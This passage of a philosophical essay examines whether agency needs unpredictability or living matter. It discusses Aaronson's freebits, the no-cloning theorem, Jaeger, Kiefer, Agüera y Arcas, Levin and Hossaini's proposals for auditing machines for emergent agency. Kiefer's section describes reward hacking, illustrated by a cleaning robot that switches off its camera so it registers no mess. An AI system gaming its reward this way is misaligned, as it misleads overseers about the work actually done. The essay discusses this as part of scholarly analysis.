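Aaronson asks whether anyone could physically get the information needed to predict a person's choices without destroying the brain. He thinks people could be free in a universe that runs entirely on mathematical laws, but he finds it hard to call them free if someone could build a machine that reliably predicted their choices. He does not require people to be completely unpredictable. He once wrote a simple program that correctly guessed which of two keys a user would press next about 70 per cent of the time. He regards this sort of predictability as ordinary, because people would have no stable character without it.

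Aaronson's proposal is the strongest version of the view that freedom needs unpredictability, partly because he rejects the usual argument from quantum chance. Hardly anyone would call a radioactive nucleus free, since physicists know the odds of its decay precisely. Aaronson imagines a robot that gets its random numbers from decaying nuclei, and argues that if the robot has free will, it would keep it after engineers replaced the nuclei with a pseudorandom simulation. By the same reasoning, ordinary thermal noise does not make Live any freer than Tape.

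Aaronson thinks freedom requires *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, which is uncertainty that nobody can assign agreed odds to. Suppose a program crashes only when its random-number generator produces 3456. The programmer can calculate how often this will happen. She could not do so if the crash depended on a user typing 3456, because she does not know what users will want to type.

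A digital agent has no such protection from prediction. Anyone with access to its memory can copy it, return it to an earlier state, or run the copy ahead to see what it will do. Connecting the agent to a source of physical noise makes its next action harder to predict, but engineers can save the noise as digits and replay it later. Aaronson argues that a perfect predictor of a person would in effect be a second copy of that person. This raises awkward questions, such as whether it would be murder to delete the backup a climber made of herself before a dangerous trip if she came home safely.

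Quantum theory might prevent anyone from copying a brain. The *no-cloning theorem* shows that no device can copy every unknown quantum state. A quantum bit can be in a combination α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where |0⟩ and |1⟩ are its two basic states and the numbers α and β determine the odds of finding it in each. Suppose a device copies the basic states, turning |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. Quantum theory requires the device to act on each part of a combination separately, so it turns α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into α|00⟩ + β|11⟩. But two true copies would be in the state α<sup>2</sup>|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β<sup>2</sup>|11⟩. These states agree only if α or β is zero, so the device can't copy any state that combines |0⟩ and |1⟩.

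The theorem alone does not rule out copying a brain well enough to predict it. A laptop also contains quantum states that nobody can copy, but its owner can copy all its files because the files do not depend on those states. Nobody knows whether a brain's decisions similarly depend only on things that someone could measure and copy, or whether unknown quantum states keep affecting them. Aaronson considers this an open scientific question.

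Aaronson's proposal also requires that nobody can calculate the odds for these states. If a photon that reaches the brain comes from a laser, a predictor can measure the laser and calculate the odds of the photon's possible effects. Aaronson therefore needs what he calls *freebits*, quantum bits whose uncertainty goes back to the beginning of the universe without passing through anything a predictor could have measured. Photons from the cosmic microwave background might qualify, but he raises two problems. These photons set out about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, from hot matter that a predictor might have been able to measure. They also wouldn't reach someone deep in a mine, so she might lose her freedom while she was there.

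A photon could plausibly affect a decision by disturbing molecules near an ion channel, since collisions amplify small disturbances quickly. Aaronson says researchers would need to find out how long such a disturbance takes to change what the brain does. They would also need to know whether the photon has other large-scale effects, because a predictor could measure those instead.

Even if freebits exist, it is hard to see why they would make a choice more the agent's own, because a photon from the early universe looks like one more outside influence. Aaronson suggests that a person's choice today might explain the photon's earlier state, rather than the reverse, since the basic equations of physics work equally well forwards and backwards in time. He allows this only for states that nobody could have measured without risking disturbing them, so nobody could use it to change recorded history.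 He sees no contradiction in the idea but remains sceptical of the whole picture.

If Aaronson's view holds for cockroaches as well as people, Tape could not exist, because nobody could put a second cockroach into exactly the same state as Live. The equivalent experiment would be easy with a digital agent. This would be a difference between brains and ordinary computers, and Aaronson thinks it could matter morally. He would treat deleting the only copy of an emulated human brain as murder, but deleting one of several copies as property damage at worst.

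The difference would not be one of biological agency, though. If someone found a way to copy a bacterium perfectly, both bacteria would still swim towards sugar to keep themselves alive. The difference would not necessarily separate living things from machines either. Aaronson describes research on quantum copy-protection, which aims to store a program in quantum states that let people run it but make copying it infeasible. An artificial agent that depended on such states might be as hard to copy as a brain, even with no living matter in it.

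## Philosophical arguments: whether agency needs living matter

Even if unpredictability has nothing to do with agency, so that Tape the cockroach is as much an agent as Live, a silicon machine might still be unable to become an agent. Organicists think that only living things can be agents, though they disagree about whether this is because of living things' history, their materials or the way they produce themselves. Functionalists reply that agency is something a system does, so anything that does the same things as an agent is also an agent. Much of the dispute is about which of a living agent's activities another system would have to share.

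### History, norms and materials

Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) conclude in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* that the simplest agent is a single cell. A cell maintains itself and changes its surroundings for its own benefit, for example by feeding on another organism, and it can fail. A virus does not qualify because it can do nothing without a host cell. They think machines are also unlikely ever to qualify, for reasons concerning history, norms and materials.

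Organisms today come from earlier organisms, whereas a flame can start wherever there is fuel and enough heat. This history explains how organisms came to be so complicated, but that does not make it part of what agency is. The first cells cannot have had cells as parents. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and happening to assemble a perfect copy of a man. A bacterium assembled in this way would swim towards sugar like any other, and it would be odd to call its daughters agents but not the bacterium itself. Some programs also have ancestors, including the replicators in the BFF soup.

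On norms, Soto and Sonnenschein cite the anatomist Xavier Bichat, who remarked that rocks and planets do not fall ill. An organism can be in a bad state by its own standard, because some states kill it, whereas a thermostat stuck on full heat is faulty only by the householder's standard. Soto and Sonnenschein therefore ask who would judge whether an AI system's action had succeeded, the system or its creator. Anyone who defends machine agency has to answer this question, because if only the creator can judge, the agency belongs to the creator.

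Their argument from materials is weaker. A hammer can be made of various materials, but they argue that what an organism does can't be separated from the proteins, DNA and membranes that do it, and conclude that agency probably can't be either. But in 2015 Michael Hoesl, Nediljko Budisa and colleagues reported that they had gradually adapted *E. coli* to build its proteins with an artificial substitute for the amino acid tryptophan, which its genes specify in more than 20,000 places. The bacteria kept growing with a material their ancestors had never used. The experiment also shows that materials matter, because the bacteria needed a long time to adapt even though the substitute was chemically similar to tryptophan. It cannot show whether something as different as silicon would work.

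All known agents consist of organic molecules, but this does not prove that agency needs living matter. Chemists knew urea only as a product of living bodies until 1828, when Friedrich Wöhler made it from an inorganic salt.

### Jaeger's three differences

The biologist Johannes Jaeger argues in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* that organisms and algorithms differ in self-production, in embodiment and in the kind of world they exist in. Unlike Soto and Sonnenschein, he holds that living matter is special because of how it is organised, not what it is made of. His argument therefore allows, in principle, for an agent made of other materials.

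Jaeger describes self-production as a loop in the cell. Metabolism makes proteins and lipids, which fold and assemble correctly only if the fluid inside the cell has the right composition. Pumps and channels in the membrane maintain that composition, and they consist of proteins that metabolism made. The cell must keep using energy to maintain this loop, which gives it a goal nobody assigned. An algorithm uses no energy to persist, and its owner can store, erase and reload it without harming it.

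The last contrast is less sharp than it looks, because laboratories keep bacteria frozen for decades and then revive them. A frozen bacterium does no more to persist than a stored program. Once it thaws, its proteins start to wear out and it has to replace them, whereas a running program does not replace the worn parts of its computer.

Embodiment concerns the separation of software from hardware, which engineers maintain so that one computer can run many programs. In a cell, genes specify enzymes, and enzymes read and copy genes. Genes do not spell out how a protein folds, which depends on physics and on the state of the whole cell. Jaeger concludes that a robot body would not remove this difference between computers and cells, because people would still have to supply the sensors, the motors and the rules that connect them to the program. To remove it, the algorithm would have to generate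 its own hardware to suit its own goals.

Cells do, however, allow some separation between the genome and the machinery that reads it. In 2010 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute synthesised the genome of one bacterial species from a sequence stored on a computer and put it into a cell of another species. The cell's descendants had the proteins of the species whose genome they carried. A genome can therefore move between cells somewhat as a program moves between computers, although it needs a living cell with the machinery to read it.

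Jaeger's third difference is that an organism lives in a large world, where it must first work out what is relevant. He adds that an organism makes its own sensors, so it meets the world from a point of view it has built itself. This difference, like embodiment, depends on self-production. A robot that built and repaired its own sensors in order to survive would have such a point of view. Jaeger considers the obstacles to building such a robot daunting, and expects that artificial general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come from a biological laboratory.

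### Coupling between scales

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, argues that organisms and digital computers differ in how the random motion of their smallest parts affects the whole. A digital chip works only if that motion does not disturb its 0s and 1s. In an organism, he argues, small fluctuations combine to change what the whole does, and the whole in turn influences its parts. He compares a digital program to a sign made of flaming letters. Someone controls the shapes of the letters from outside, and light bulbs would spell the message just as well, so the fire's own activity contributes nothing to the message.

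Kiefer uses several mathematical measures of motivation to describe what drives living things. One is *empowerment*, which depends on the quantity *I*(*S*;*A*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S*|*A*). *H*(*S*) measures, in bits, how varied an agent's future states are. *H*(*S*|*A*) measures how uncertain those states remain to someone who knows which action the agent took. An agent therefore scores well only if its options are both varied and under its control. An animal that chooses equally often among four open paths to different places scores 2 bits. If the ground is so slippery that the animal ends up on a random path whatever it tries, both terms are 2 bits and the score is zero. The score is also zero in a tunnel with one exit, where both terms are zero.

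A program can calculate this quantity and act to increase it. Kiefer thinks that is not enough, because in a real agent the physical tendency towards disorder has to drive the behaviour directly. He believes the lack of this direct drive explains *reward hacking*, in which an AI system scores well in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a cleaning robot might switch off its camera so that it registers no mess. Such a system has no reason to change its goal, because it would judge any change by the goal it already has, whereas people can revise even deep habits. But Kiefer acknowledges that people also hack their own rewards, for instance with drugs. A poorly specified goal also explains the robot's behaviour just as well.

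Kiefer accepts that knowledge can exist in many materials but denies that life can. He makes a possible exception for hardware that uses its own noise to represent uncertainty, as p-bits do, and thinks such hardware can achieve the right coupling on a small scale. His argument therefore excludes ordinary digital computers but not silicon as such. It also doesn't depend on premise 1, because he says it makes little difference whether the fluctuations are truly random or only very complicated.

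Kiefer's argument is weakened by his extremely broad idea of life. He describes a fire as life in an elementary sense and calls life an aspect of all physical things, so coupling alone does not distinguish a bacterium from a fire. Dorval and White's experiment also poses a problem for his argument, because the computer that restored the neuron's rhythm was a digital link between scales.

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru make a related argument about consciousness, which they call biological computationalism. They accept that brains compute, but argue that this computation mixes discrete impulses with continuous voltages and chemical gradients, cannot be divided neatly into levels, and depends on the brain's limited energy supply. They allow that new kinds of machine might be conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, considers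 real artificial consciousness unlikely if AI continues to develop as it does now, but more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. Neither argument applies directly to agency, because most accounts of agency include bacteria regardless of whether they are conscious.

### How much a function includes

In an essay for the Long Now Foundation, Agüera y Arcas (2025) traces functionalism to Turing's proof that one universal machine can reproduce the output of any other machine from a description of it. Silicon chips, cogs, or a person with pencil and paper can therefore carry out the same computation, which philosophers call *multiple realisability*. He argues that bodies rely on it too. Cells make ATP, the molecule that carries their energy, by one pathway that uses oxygen and another that does not, and he says it doesn't matter to the rest of the body which pathway supplies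 it.

But the two pathways have the same function only if it is described loosely, as making ATP. A human cell gets about 30 molecules of ATP from one molecule of glucose with oxygen, and 2 without. A sprinter's muscles can rely heavily on the pathway without oxygen for a short time, but it uses about 15 times as much glucose for the same energy and produces lactate that the body has to process. Only the pathway that uses oxygen makes enough ATP to keep a person alive. Agüera y Arcas mentions the by-products but leaves their removal to other functions.

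The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* that a functionalist can reject the usual claims about multiple realisability, at least for mental states like those of humans. Similar reasoning applies to a cell. If its function includes obtaining energy, replacing its parts and maintaining its boundary, few other materials may be able to do all of this. Materials then matter because of what they can do, and the argument doesn't require any special ingredient of life. Biological agency involves a system's need to keep itself going, so a description of it has to include that upkeep.

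The enactivist school of thought holds that minds and life share the same organisation. Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands report in *Strange (mental) machines* that this idea has recently lost support in cognitive science, but they doubt that computational accounts can replace it.

### Replacing a brain and replacing a cell

In 1995 the philosopher David Chalmers imagined surgeons replacing someone's neurons one at a time with silicon chips. Each chip responds to every input exactly as the neuron did, so her behaviour never changes. If her consciousness faded along the way, she might see a bright red as a dull pink while sincerely insisting it was bright red. Chalmers found it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about her own experience. He concluded that two systems with the same detailed functional organisation would have the same experience, whatever they were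 made of.

The argument can be adapted to agency. If the patient still makes plans and carries them out, it is hard to see which chip could have ended her agency. The argument is fairly persuasive here because each chip preserves the signals that her plans depend on. Gradual change is not proof by itself, since removing grains one at a time eventually destroys a heap of sand. Her living body also still feeds the whole system and repairs much of it.

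A bacterium is a harder case. Suppose engineers replace all its working parts, including its roughly 1,000 kinds of enzyme, one kind at a time, with tiny devices that do the same jobs, run on a long-lasting battery and never wear out. After every step it swims towards sugar as before, but by the end it no longer needs the sugar to stay alive. The share of its working parts that it makes for itself has fallen from 100 per cent to zero. Anyone with the right instruments could measure this loss, unlike a loss of consciousness.

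A functionalist can object that the engineers left out part of what an enzyme does, because a real enzyme wears out and helps the cell make new enzymes. If the devices also wore out, and the system used food from its surroundings to build their replacements, the system would still produce itself throughout the process. This objection is good, and it would hold whatever the devices were made of. But ordinary chips would fail this test because they take no part in making their replacements. The thought experiment therefore gives some reason to think agency does not need organic matter, but no reason to think present computers have agency.

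### Von Neumann's constructor

Agüera y Arcas goes further than most functionalists and argues that life is already a form of computation. His main evidence is the mathematician John von Neumann's work on self-reproduction. Antikythera's *Origins*, a chapter of Agüera y Arcas's book, describes a machine that von Neumann imagined in a 1951 paper. The machine paddles around a reservoir full of floating standard parts and collects what it needs to build a copy of itself.

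A machine that carries a complete plan of itself seems to face an endless regress, because the plan would have to include the plan, which would have to include the plan again. Von Neumann's solution was to use the plan twice:

1. A *constructor* reads the plan from a tape and builds the machine it describes, including a new constructor and a new copier.
2. The *copier* duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and the parent gives this duplicate to the new machine.

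The tape therefore never has to describe itself. Offspring inherit any mutation in the tape, so the machines can evolve. Cells also use DNA in both ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it before they divide.

Von Neumann also designed a self-reproducing pattern on a grid of squares. According to Agüera y Arcas, a computer first ran it successfully in 1994. The pattern occupied 6,329 squares, read a tape of 145,315 more, and took 63 billion steps to reproduce.

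Agüera y Arcas concludes that life is inherently computational because a universal constructor is a universal Turing machine with a body. But even if every living thing computes, a thing can compute without being alive. A universal constructor must be able to follow instructions, but a universal Turing machine doesn't have to build anything, just as a laptop can simulate a factory but can't make a screw. Turing showed that all universal computers can produce the same outputs from the same inputs, not that they can all gather materials or obtain energy. Von Neumann's constructor, a pattern on a grid, didn't have to do either because the grid's rules let it change squares without using materials or energy.

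Agüera y Arcas answers the objection that people have to build a computer's hardware by comparing a cochlear implant to a kidney. Neither can reproduce by itself, and both depend on a larger system to make more of them. He would therefore count people and their technology together as one living system. That may be reasonable, but being part of an agent doesn't make a kidney an agent. An AI system could similarly belong to a self-producing network without having goals of its own.

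Antikythera's *Survival*, a later chapter of the book, offers an answer to Soto and Sonnenschein's question about who judges success. It describes a bacterium as having a model of the joint probability *P*(*X*,*H*,*O*), where *X* is what it senses outside, *H* is its internal state, such as hunger, and *O* is its actions. Bacteria whose models lead them into fatal states leave fewer descendants, and the survivors tend to act in ways that keep them alive. Survival therefore sets a standard of good and bad without anyone handing out rewards.

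A note to the chapter also counts thermostats and cruise missiles as purposive, though they don't fit the chapter's account very well. A thermostat loses nothing if the room is cold, and a cruise missile destroys itself when it succeeds. Survival could still set a standard for machines that had to act to keep existing.

### Levin on useful descriptions

The biologist Michael Levin, who wrote the Noema essay on whether living things are machines, thinks the question is badly posed. He sees "machine" and "organism" as descriptions that people choose for particular purposes, and thinks nothing is simply one or the other. It is useful for an orthopaedic surgeon to treat a knee as a mechanical joint, but a psychotherapist who treated a patient as a machine would achieve little. Levin compares systems by asking how people can change their behaviour. People have to replace a clock's parts, but they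 can just change a thermostat's setting, train a dog with rewards, and may be able to persuade a person with reasons.

His laboratory's experiments on flatworms show why he finds this useful. In work reported in 2010, researchers cut up the worms and briefly blocked the channels through which neighbouring cells share electrical signals. Some pieces grew a head at each end. Weeks later, the researchers cut these worms again without repeating the treatment, and the pieces still grew two heads, although nobody had edited their DNA. Levin describes this as changing the worm's target shape, like changing the setting on a thermostat.

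In 2024 Taining Zhang, Adam Goldstein and Levin reported similar flexibility in sorting programs in which each number in a list moves itself according to a simple rule. When some numbers could not move, the others still often sorted themselves around the stuck ones, although the programs had no rule for handling such faults.

Levin's approach is a good response to the argument that a computer cannot be an agent because it is a machine. But a description can be useful without showing where a system's goals come from. A player may do well to treat a chess program as if it wants to win, even though losing does not harm the program. A chemist can also investigate whether a system makes its own parts, and the answer does not depend on which description Levin prefers.

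### A simulated storm and a simulated calculator

The philosopher John Searle, whom Agüera y Arcas quotes, observed that nobody expects a computer simulation of a storm to make anyone wet, and asked why anyone would then expect a simulation of mental processes to have mental processes. A common reply is that some simulations do produce the real thing. When someone enters 7 + 5 on a phone that simulates a pocket calculator, the phone really adds the numbers and displays 12.

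A simulation of a storm contains no water, so it cannot make anyone wet. A calculator only has to produce the right symbols in response to the symbols it receives, so a simulation of one calculates as well as the original. Simulating something therefore reproduces it if it consists only of the right relation between inputs and outputs, but not if it consists of a particular physical effect.

One part of agency, choosing between options, is like the calculator, while another is like the storm. A bacterium chooses whether to tumble by comparing recent signals with earlier ones. If its receptors detect 12 food molecules in one second and only 9 in the second before, the food may be increasing, so it tends to keep swimming. A simulated bacterium with the same counts really makes this comparison, just as the phone calculator really adds.

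Simulating self-maintenance doesn't produce it, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet. If the two graphics processors that simulated the minimal cell drew 300 watts each, a six-day run would have used about 86 kilowatt-hours of electricity. None of that energy came from the simulated cell's food, and the processors would keep running even if the simulated cell starved.

A functionalist might reply that a simulated storm does drench a simulated town, and that a simulated cell likewise feeds itself in a simulated world. Antikythera's *Survival* includes a simulation of this kind, in which bacteria gain energy under a moving light and lose it elsewhere. They die when their energy reaches zero and divide when it passes a threshold, so effective ways of following the light spread through the population. This selection is real because some patterns stay in the computer's memory and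 others disappear from it.

The critic can answer that the simulated bacteria need light only because a programmer wrote a rule that deletes them at zero energy, and the programmer could remove that rule. Nobody can exempt a real bacterium from its need for energy. This difference is real but not obviously decisive, since a real bacterium did not choose the laws of physics either. A more serious difference is that finding simulated light does not help maintain the electricity supply or the chips that the simulated bacteria actually depend on.

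### A robot that finds its own energy

A robot that must find its own energy removes part of this difference. In 2010 Ioannis Ieropoulos and colleagues in Bristol described EcoBot-III, a robot powered by microbial fuel cells, in which living bacteria break down food and release electrons. The robot collected food and water from dispensers, expelled its waste and kept itself running for seven days. Its feeding was real rather than simulated, because it would eventually have stopped without food.

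EcoBot-III still could not replace its own worn parts, and its designers had decided that it should look for food. The table compares it with other systems.

| System | Obtains its own energy | Makes its own parts | Source of its goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | no | no | designer and householder |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | returns to a charger | no | designer and owner |
| EcoBot-III | yes, from dispensers | no | designers |
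| BFF replicator | no | copies its code but not its hardware | survival of earlier copies, if it has goals |
| Bacterium | yes | yes | survival of its ancestors |

Needing energy therefore does not by itself make a robot an agent in the biological sense. The case would be much stronger for robots that also built their own replacement parts and made slightly varied copies of themselves. Robots that did not look for energy would die out. After many generations, the remaining robots would seek energy because doing so had helped their ancestors survive and copy themselves, whatever the first designers had wanted, and their success would no longer depend on a designer's judgement. Anyone who still denied that they were agents would have only the weak argument that they are made of the wrong materials.

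### Hossaini's agents without much intelligence

Hossaini takes a position between the organicists and the functionalists. He agrees with Soto and Sonnenschein that current AI systems pursue only the goals people give them, but he thinks engineers could create machines with biological agency, perhaps by accident. He combines two of Kauffman's definitions into one that requires an agent to produce its own components, reproduce, and capture energy to do work in repeated cycles. This definition requires neither organic matter nor intelligence.

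Bacteria and slime moulds were agents long before brains evolved, and Hossaini argues that machines might follow the same route. He cites research on bees, which can solve counting tasks without any concept of number. They fly past the items in a particular way, which leaves their brains less to calculate. In 1998 other researchers described a crude robot whose simple neural network learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects, helped by the robot's limited vision and movement. Hossaini warns that if such a robot could also build its own replacements, it could spread like an invasive species and cause widespread harm. Computer viruses already copy themselves, and he thinks they could become dangerously unpredictable if they also began to mutate spontaneously.

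Hossaini therefore wants regulators to measure physical properties of machines rather than speculate about their motives. He proposes:

- standards that limit machines' ability to take energy directly from their surroundings;
- energy audits of digital systems, to detect agents that nobody designed;
- a Search for Emergent Agency on the Internet, modelled on the search for radio signals from aliens, to look for unusual flows of energy and information;
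- methods of containment adapted from those used against epidemics.

Energy use is easier to track than motives, but these measures would need refining. For example, a solar-powered garden lamp takes energy directly from its surroundings but is no threat. A program hidden on one 500-watt server in a 100-megawatt data centre would account for only 0.0005 per cent of the electricity, so auditors would have to monitor individual machines. Much of the unexplained use they found would probably come from people, such as criminals secretly mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers.

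Reproduction is also a poor test of whether an individual is an agent, because a mule is an agent even though it is almost always sterile. Reproduction matters more for whether agency can evolve and spread without a designer. An audit would be more informative if it looked for machines that capture energy and use it to build more machines that do the same.
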